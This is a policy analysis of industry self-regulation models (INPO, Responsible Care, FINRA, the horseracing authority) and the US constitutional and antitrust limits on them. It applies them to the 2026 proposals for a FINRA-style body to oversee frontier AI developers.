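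The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. King and Lenox also ran a version of their analysis that controls for fixed differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. That version can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. None of the tests showed that the program helped. But King and Lenox looked only at emissions and noted that members might have improved in other ways, as some later research on accidents suggests they did.

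### Adding outside certification

By 2002 the association had renamed itself the American Chemistry Council and was replacing the old codes. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox by pointing to a new management system and a security program with outside verification. According to a federal report cited in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King and Lenox's research contributed directly to the reform. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

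Two studies that compared members with non-members before and after the introduction of third-party certification found no clear benefit, although certification had seemed to fix the program's most obvious weakness. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covered 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions.

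Accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit. Emissions are easier to measure, so the second result is stronger evidence. A likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have one without polluting less. Certifying that an AI developer had a procedure for monitoring acceleration would likewise reveal little about whether the developer acted on what it found.

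More than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, which credits the program with reducing some kinds of emissions. But emissions also fell in the 1990s, when non-members were improving faster than members.

### Why one had more force than the other

| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
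| What one firm's accident costs the others | Higher insurance and liability costs, and public support | Mainly reputation |
| Who can see a firm's performance | Other members, the insurer and NRC inspectors | Anyone, for reported emissions; for the codes, mainly the firm itself until 2005 |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, an appeal to the firm's board, suspension | Gentle peer pressure, with expulsion possible |
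| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | Agencies that enforce pollution and safety laws, but not the codes |

Legal power made a large difference, but INPO did not need to hold it. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also write that INPO twice revealed its assessments to the NRC, and that one disclosure led to a shutdown. The claim about the shutdown doesn't fit what happened at Peach Bottom, where the NRC closed the plant on evidence from the contract engineers, more than nine months before Pate's letter. The NRC's power still gave INPO's warnings weight, but INPO waited a long time to make full use of that power.

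The NRC can't be the whole explanation, because chemical companies also faced government regulators. Shared financial risk probably mattered too. A nuclear utility that cut corners put other utilities' money at risk, whereas a chemical company that polluted more than others saved money for itself and spread the damage to its reputation across the industry. Utilities could also send their own engineers to judge how well a plant was run, while Responsible Care relied on companies to grade themselves.

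Nuclear utilities also competed much less than chemical companies, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew. That is changing as new companies enter the industry. Place told Gallier that reactor developers want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so it can talk to some of them. Frontier developers would be even more reluctant to let rivals' engineers inspect their work. An AI body would probably need its own full-time inspectors, which would remove much of the peer pressure INPO relies on.

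After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission asked whether oil companies could create an organization like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

### Secrecy and candor

INPO does not publish its evaluations, so the public can't judge whether it is strict enough. GAO also found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One case concerned a type of relief valve that had caused problems at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices whether or not INPO had issued a warning.

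The NRC had also cut back its special inspections of how plants were managed. It carried out ten in 1981, but decided the next year to do only three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The model of agency threats predicts this when a private body inspects enough, but the public could not check whether INPO did.

INPO replies that people speak more freely when their words stay private. Its officials told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 1990, when it let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on safety incidents. Much of the factual information about these incidents was already public, because utilities have to report them to the NRC. The secrecy mainly covered INPO's analysis and its opinion of each plant.

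The argument is reasonable, but Peach Bottom weakens it. Philadelphia Electric was assured of confidentiality, yet Pate concluded that its managers had not been fully truthful with INPO. Public data allowed two academics to show that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was failing, although the data did not make the program work. Nobody outside the nuclear industry could evaluate INPO this way.

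As a compromise, the NRC gave its own staff access to INPO evaluations that the public couldn't see. Since August 1990 it has required its resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, to read them and check that utilities have reported any serious safety problems. Under the 1990 rules, the inspectors could not take copies or use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action. This restriction does little to hinder the NRC, because its inspectors can examine the plants themselves. An AI regulator with no inspectors inside the companies might have no evidence of acceleration besides such evaluations, and the same restriction would prevent it from acting on them.

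## What constitutional and antitrust law allow a private regulator to do

INPO uses no government power, so its work raises few constitutional questions. FINRA uses government power when it expels a firm, because federal law then keeps the firm out of the industry. A compulsory body for frontier AI would also use government power, so it would have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, the US constitutional rule that a private body may use regulatory power only under a public authority's control. How fast the body could respond to evidence of accelerating progress would depend partly on how much control the courts require, and on whether the supervising agency must review a decision before it takes effect or can do so afterward.

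### From coal boards to the phone subsidy

The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in two cases about coal. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on maximum hours and minimum wages that also bound producers who had not agreed. The Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that the law gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. No public official had to approve the result.

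Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). According to *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), the Court accepted the boards because they aided the commission and worked under its authority. Both laws relied on the industry's knowledge, but only the second made a public body responsible for the decision.

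The doctrine then attracted so little attention that a Harvard Law Review comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), called it dead to both academia and the courts. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that the doctrine still applies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecom companies to pay for affordable phone and internet service, and a private company prepares the financial projections behind the charge. The Court approved this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before they take effect, and because the company makes no policy.

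Agency control can be quick. Under the FCC's regulations, the projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An AI body that collected compute records, estimated how much AI was speeding up research and recommended a response would probably survive a challenge under this decision. It would have a weaker case if it gave orders itself, because the company in the Court's decision did little more than arithmetic.

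### Alpine Securities and the rushed expulsion

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, tested whether FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged customers unreasonable fees and misused their money. The panel ordered Alpine to stop and expelled it, but the expulsion did not take effect while Alpine appealed within FINRA. In April 2023 FINRA's enforcement staff accused the firm of violating that order more than 35,000 times and opened an expedited case to expel it immediately.

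Alpine asked a federal court to block the case. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), Alpine argued that if FINRA is a private body, the government has given it too much power, and that if FINRA is instead part of the government, its expedited proceedings violate the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Alpine was likely to win the first argument with respect to the expulsion. An expelled firm has to stop trading at once and may lose its customers and staff before the SEC reverses the decision. FINRA would then have put the firm out of business without any public official's approval. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion on the merits or Alpine had missed its chance to ask for a review.

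The court left most of FINRA's powers in place, so FINRA could continue the expedited hearing and reach a decision. The court did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) points out. It ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so even its view of expulsions was not final. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding because, in his view, FINRA uses significant executive power at every stage without enough review by the SEC.

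Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the majority said twice that FINRA was not enforcing federal law or SEC regulations against Alpine. An AI body enforcing a federal safety statute might therefore face a stricter test than one enforcing only its own rules.

Chief Justice John Roberts denied a request for a stay in March 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. Other challenges have continued. Ryan (2026), in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, objects that private regulators deprive people of jury trials. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to fine someone for securities fraud. If courts extended that ruling to private regulators, a developer facing a large fine could insist on a jury trial, which would add months or years to the case.

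Under Alpine's reasoning, an AI body's most severe sanctions may have to wait until the supervising agency has reviewed them. The reasoning could also apply to FINRA's ordinary expulsions, which normally take effect before the SEC finishes its review. The Cato Institute argues that an AI body would have similar power if it could expel a developer, revoke its certification or block a model's release, with billions of dollars at stake.

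A short delay to a release is easier to defend than an expulsion, because a developer can still release a model three weeks late, while a brokerage that has closed may never reopen. Agencies can move quickly, as the SEC did in 1996 when it approved the NASD's reorganization in a day. But the NASD had asked for that decision, while a developer would probably dispute both the evidence and its meaning. Congress could require the agency to confirm or cancel an emergency order within a few days. The agency would then need its own experts, with access to the developer's data before the dispute began, which would weaken the argument that an SRO is needed for its expertise.

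### Horse racing and the power to edit rules

Litigation over horse racing has gone furthest in testing how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it.

At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule was bad. For example, when people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's views (Duncan, 2026, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*). In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional.

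Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, using wording from the law that governs the SEC and FINRA. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended system accept the authority's power to write rules.

The power to edit matters even if the agency rarely uses it. An agency that can only accept or reject a rule may accept a weak one because having no rule would be worse. If it can also edit the rule, it has no such excuse, so the public can hold it responsible for the result. FERC can reject NERC's standards but not edit them, so NERC is in a stronger legal position than the horseracing authority was in 2022, though probably a weaker one than FINRA. The SEC's powers would be the safer model for an AI body, and they would also let the overseeing agency act if the members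 stalled.

The doctrine could also limit an SRO's power to issue new interpretations that take effect on filing. Thomas reads it as prohibiting an SRO's rules from taking effect without government approval. The horseracing authority conceded that its guidance does not have the force of law. If an AI body used an interpretation to impose a substantial new duty immediately, developers could argue that the interpretation was really an unapproved rule. The body would be safer from that challenge if the agency had already approved a detailed rule, such as one listing the stronger safeguards that each level of automation would trigger.

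### The split over enforcement

The appeals courts still disagree about whether the authority can enforce its rules.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | The Fifth Circuit strikes down the authority's power to write rules |
| December 2022 | Congress lets the FTC change the rules |
| March 2023 | The Sixth Circuit upholds the amended law, including enforcement |
| July 2024 | The Fifth Circuit accepts the rulemaking system but strikes down enforcement |
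| September 2024 | The Eighth Circuit upholds enforcement |
| June 2025 | The Supreme Court tells the appeals courts to reconsider after *Consumers' Research* |
| December 2025 | The Sixth Circuit upholds the law again |
| June 2026 | The Fifth Circuit strikes down enforcement again |

Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote the Fifth Circuit's 2026 opinion on the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. The authority can investigate people, demand records, search property, impose fines and sue for injunctions, all without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a penalty later, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime, and the FTC has no role in the lawsuits. In one case, the authority fined a veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban over two forgotten buckets of a newly banned substance.

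Duncan compares the system to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the mayor can cancel a fine, the enthusiasts are the ones enforcing the law.

The Sixth Circuit disagreed in a December 2025 opinion by Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton. It held that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control every part of the authority's enforcement, for example by restricting searches. The challengers had asked the court to strike down the enforcement provisions in all circumstances, so the possibility of such control was enough to defeat their challenge. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had given enforcement to the authority, and that the FTC can't rewrite a statute by issuing a rule.

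Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI statute by giving the agency the necessary powers directly. The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the horseracing authority because the SEC can investigate and punish brokers itself, take away FINRA's enforcement role and remove its directors. The court gave no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. It also pointed to the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf but allows the government to take over or dismiss the case. An AI agency with a similar power could stop a bad investigation without approving every investigation in advance, so this oversight would cause little delay.

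Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana petitioned the Supreme Court on 15 May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026). The National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association (2026), which won in the Fifth Circuit, asked the justices to consider the two cases together. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority completed its response on 28 August (*Certificate of Compliance*, 2026), when the justices had not yet decided whether to hear the case. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the authority can continue its work in most of that region during the litigation.

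A Supreme Court decision in either case could change what an AI body may do, so if Congress legislated now, it would have to plan for both outcomes. The safest course would be to meet the Fifth Circuit's requirements, since a law that did so would almost certainly satisfy the Sixth Circuit too.

### Independence from the president

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from dismissing FTC commissioners without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which courts had used to protect members of many other boards and commissions from such dismissals.

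Thomas concludes that the president will be able to control any agency that supervises a private AI regulator, and that independence will have to come from the regulator's own board. Thomas would let only the board remove its members and would give them staggered terms of more than four years, so that a new president could not quickly replace them.

This would protect the board members' jobs more than their decisions. The private nondelegation doctrine requires the agency to control the body, and after *Slaughter* the president controls the agency. A president who thought concerns about AI acceleration were exaggerated could direct the agency to reject the board's rules and reverse its penalties. The board could still collect evidence and make recommendations, which would make it harder for the president to ignore the problem quietly.

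The proposed protection for board members also carries a legal risk. Duncan counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as evidence that the SEC controls FINRA, and contrasted FINRA with the horseracing authority, where only the board can remove directors. Thomas's proposed agency would have other strong powers, including direct enforcement and budget approval, so a court might still accept the design. But the design would be legally safer if Congress let the agency remove board members for serious misconduct.

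### The constitutional case against an AI body

Kevin Frazier accepts much of the practical case for delegation but thinks its supporters have more to prove. In the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, which Legal Theory Blog published, Frazier treats the government's shortcomings in judging frontier risks as a serious argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority. Other countries might also accept tests from an independent body more readily than tests from the US government. But audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly, and Frazier warns that its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

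The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, goes much further. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that there can be no FINRA for AI because FINRA is unconstitutional. FINRA enforces federal law, but its examiners, enforcement staff and rule writers are not appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. The foundation made the same argument in a brief supporting the challenge to FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

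Thomas had published the design for an AI body a week earlier. Under it, the agency would approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to punish developers itself. These safeguards are a good answer to the nondelegation problem but not to Morgan's appointments objection, because close supervision of FINRA's staff does not make them properly appointed officers.

The Appointments Clause applies to the government, and courts generally treat self-regulatory organizations as private. The Supreme Court's main test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak. A corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law to serve public goals and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit used this test to reject an Appointments Clause challenge to the horseracing authority, in the same opinion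 that struck down the authority's enforcement powers.

Morgan would therefore need the courts to change direction, which they could do because the D.C. court left the question open in Alpine's case. In the meantime, an AI body may violate the nondelegation doctrine if the agency has too little control over it. But if the government appoints most of the body's directors, a court may decide that it is part of the government and subject to the Appointments Clause. Thomas suggests that Congress could name the first independent directors in the statute. A one-time choice probably would not amount to permanent control, but challengers could argue that it does.

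The Washington Examiner suggests starting with a voluntary body and calls the later move to compulsory participation the "constitutional hinge". A truly voluntary body would avoid most of these objections because it would not use government power. But its members would have less protection from antitrust law.

### When competitors agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

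Suppose three frontier developers see signs that AI is rapidly speeding up their research, and agree to delay their next models by six months. Customers would lose six months of competition among better products. A court might accept the delay as a reasonable safety measure, or it might treat the deal as an agreement to limit output. Companies and executives can face criminal charges for the clearest violations, and customers who win a lawsuit can collect three times their losses. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against the agreement even if the developers had a good chance of winning.

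Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said that competition was pushing them to release dangerous models.

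Agreements to hold back technology also warrant suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without a trial. A broad antitrust exemption that let AI developers agree to postpone a dangerous model might also let them agree to postpone an expensive safeguard.

Even without an antitrust exemption, developers can each decide independently to delay a model, and they can send data to an outside evaluator that publishes only combined figures. They can also jointly ask the government to order a slowdown, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls antitrust the central legal limit on self-regulation and recommends carefully limiting what companies share.

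Shared safety standards are usually legal, but companies can abuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a plastic alternative, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the association's role in writing model safety codes did not protect the steel companies from antitrust law. An AI body whose largest members voted down a rival's safety method would risk the same kind of lawsuit.

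### Exemptions from antitrust law

Congress could write an antitrust exemption into the statute that creates an AI body. This would give developers the most certainty, and Thomas includes an exception for safety coordination. A 2004 law already reduces the damages that qualifying standards organizations can face, but it doesn't extend that protection to participating companies, which an AI exemption would also have to cover. Congress could reduce the risk of collusion by protecting only agreements that the agency had approved, and by excluding any agreements on prices or wages.

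An SRO without an explicit exemption from antitrust law may still have implied immunity. Courts sometimes conclude that Congress must have meant a regulatory system to replace antitrust law because the two would conflict, but they are reluctant to do so. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, without explaining why or giving the dealer a hearing. The Supreme Court refused to give the exchange immunity, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's order.

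The result was different in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), a case about brokers' fixed commissions. The Court granted antitrust immunity because the SEC had the power to supervise those commissions and was using it. Membership in an SRO alone does not provide that protection, and the Justice Department sued 24 member firms over Nasdaq prices. An AI body would therefore have a stronger case under both the nondelegation doctrine and antitrust law if a government agency really reviewed the body's decisions.

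The Defense Production Act offers companies a route to antitrust protection without a new statute. Section 708 lets the president, or an official with delegated power, sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to help with national defense, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it.

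The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. Three months is faster than most legislation, but still slow if AI capabilities are changing every few weeks. Thomas proposes using the same power to set up an early version of an AI body, which would write testing guidelines and submit them to the Commerce Department's AI testing center for approval.

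The pandemic agreement helped companies supply more of what the country needed. An agreement to withhold AI models would reduce supply, so the government would have to explain carefully how a slowdown served national defense. Even if the courts accepted that explanation, a voluntary agreement would bind only the developers that signed it, and a developer that refused could release its next model while its competitors waited.

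## The 2026 proposals for a FINRA-style frontier AI body

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both overnight. Over the next five weeks Google, the head of its AI lab and the Treasury secretary all backed some version of a FINRA-style body for frontier AI, an idea Mark Thomas had proposed in April.

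### The June export controls

The freeze was an abrupt change of policy. On 1 June the White House had issued an executive order outlining a voluntary system for reviewing new models. That approach lasted about two weeks, according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The Commerce Department then blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

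To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to everyone in early July, after testing with the Commerce Department.

The main worry was hacking. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Mythos's cyber capabilities had alarmed officials and business leaders. Both companies said the government's moves were excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, suspected a political motive and said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

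The Commerce Department moved much faster here than FINRA or NERC normally does, because it used a power it already had. This complicates the usual argument that government is too slow. But the department had no stated test for using that power, so Anthropic couldn't know in advance what would trigger or end a freeze. The evidence also concerned models that Anthropic had already released. Officials would have found it much harder to notice a model speeding up research inside the company.

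*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 2 July the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, was the obvious office to run such a system. But *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the job. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

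### Thomas's design before and after the freeze

Thomas's April version started from the Frontier Model Forum. Congress would create a supervising agency, the agency would recognize the Forum as the industry's SRO, and every member would get a board seat. In Thomas's example of a rule, a developer whose model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before releasing it. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine. The agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

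Thomas published a fuller design on 30 July that changed several parts of the proposal, mostly in ways that weaken individual members. Developers would jointly elect the industry's board members, and independent board members would outnumber them by two or three. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, instead of fees from the labs. The levy would have upper and lower limits, set as a percentage of spending on compute.

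The board is still open to capture because a new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but this rule would let the industry members veto anyone they expected to be too strict. The proposal also cites FINRA's public majority as a main defense against capture, and FINRA has since asked the SEC to let it abandon that majority.

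Thomas expects that an SRO under no pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy its statute and then stop. The agency could therefore order a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, as FERC can with NERC. Unlike FERC, it could also write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. The cold-weather case showed that such powers help only if the agency is willing to use them.

The July version may also be slower. In April, Thomas proposed that updates to test benchmarks take effect immediately and that the agency be able to suspend them afterward. The July version requires the agency to approve every new rule, a change Thomas bases on the private nondelegation doctrine. If a revised test counted as a new rule, the SRO would have to wait for approval each time it updated a test to keep up with improved models.

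Thomas also proposes that each developer name safety officers, who would need a license from the SRO to sign off on certain tests. Together the officers would form a committee that could report emerging risks directly to the SRO's board. They are the people most likely to notice that AI is speeding up research. They would still work for the developers, so a license they could take to another employer might make it easier for them to speak up.

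### Google, Hassabis and their rivals

Google published its plan on 25 June 2026 in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which links to Thomas's April article. The plan calls the new body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. A federal agency would supervise the FARO and could veto its decisions. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify the proportions.

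At first, FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would confirm to FARO that it had followed the framework. Tests against common standards would come later. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary, although the white paper suggests that they might eventually become mandatory.

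The audits look weak. Auditors would review standard sets of documents, such as model cards (developers' own summaries of how a model works and how they tested it), but would be unlikely to see the code logs or compute records that could reveal acceleration. They would send their reports to FARO in confidence, and developers could fix problems before a report was finished, which encourages quick repairs. Responsible Care's auditors also checked procedures, with no clear benefit.

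Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Developers would voluntarily give a standards body access to each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could release it in the United States.

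Hassabis is also the only one of the three to propose that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development. His essay covers this in half a sentence and doesn't specify who would decide on a slowdown, on what evidence, or how the body would enforce it. He told Axios that the body should have a mostly independent board and ideally be running by the end of the year.

The plan won unusually broad praise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. The plan may have won this support partly because it would require little at first.

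OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks in June that gave the government a more direct role. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and company policies. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn state laws such as California's into a federal system and then stop states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A stronger CAISI would be at the center of that system.

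Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Hassabis's proposal, which would start as voluntary. Amodei's agency would avoid the problem of members regulating themselves, but Congress would have to create it, and the president would control it. By July, Altman was also pushing for a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

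*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Meta, Microsoft and these three companies in November and found varied proposals without clear rules.

### The Bessent plan and the draft order

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give Wall Street and AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks are likely victims of hacking, so they would be a useful counterweight to AI companies on that risk, but they have much less reason to worry about how fast AI research is moving.

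Claims Journal notes that it was unclear what the new regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. Kahn says the SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee SROs, but FERC oversees NERC and the FTC oversees the horseracing authority. The SEC has the most experience overseeing SROs, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical knowledge and security arrangements to judge whether a model could help with a cyber or biological attack.

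During the summer the administration circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for companies that build state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress on the order had stopped by 28 August. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reports that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models and that Nvidia and other technology companies opposed it.

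Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Trump during the week of 17 August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that two options were still under discussion in early September: a FINRA-style body and a voluntary rating system like the one American film studios use. Constantin describes a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after the industry contacts the government.

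The timing of Zuckerberg's call doesn't prove that it stopped the order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. A more detailed account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the delay to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

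The three companies did start work on their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work in mid-September, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

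The Standards Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, and nobody had described any power to punish a developer. Without a supervising agency or compulsory membership, it would be a voluntary standards body, even though the companies based it on FINRA. The White House accord, also voluntary, came five days after the report.

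### How the plans compare

The table covers the three plans whose designers published them. "Open-weight" models are ones that anyone can download and run.

| | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | The same threshold at first, then one based on capabilities | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores |
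| Who sets the threshold | The supervising agency | A federal standards institute or FARO | The standards body |
| Board | Independent majority | Independents and industry, proportions open | Mostly independent |
| Funding | Levy on sellers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Supervising agency | A rebuilt CAISI in the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Unnamed federal oversight |
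| Rulemaking | SRO drafts, agency approves and can write its own | FARO sets standards, agency can veto | Body writes tests and updates them often |
| Testing | SRO tests models and audits developers | Yearly audits of procedures, later of models | Up to 30 days before release |
| Sanctions | Extra tests or monitoring, with suspensions and large fines left to the agency | Unspecified | No US release for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory |
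| Foreign models | Must meet US rules, but developers get no vote | Countries recognize each other's checks | Same tests as US models |
| Open-weight models | Agency keeps a list of approved models | No separate rules | Same tests as closed models |
| Models used only internally | Must pass safety tests | No separate tests | No separate tests |

The last row matters most for acceleration. Google and Hassabis would have a model checked just before release, when its developer might already have used it for research for months. Failing the check would keep the model from customers but wouldn't stop the developer from using it to build the next one. Thomas would have internal models tested before developers used them, and would let the SRO's staff audit training as well as release.

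None of the three proposals, not even Thomas's, would have developers report how much AI is speeding up their research. The risks they name for testing are mainly weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. A model could pass all of those tests and still double the speed of a lab's research. An SRO with the powers Thomas proposes could add a reporting rule, but its members would have to hand over some of their most closely guarded data, so the agency would probably have to order the rule.

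A fixed compute threshold would also become less reliable if research sped up. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Thomas and Google both treat the number as temporary. Hassabis's benchmarks would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

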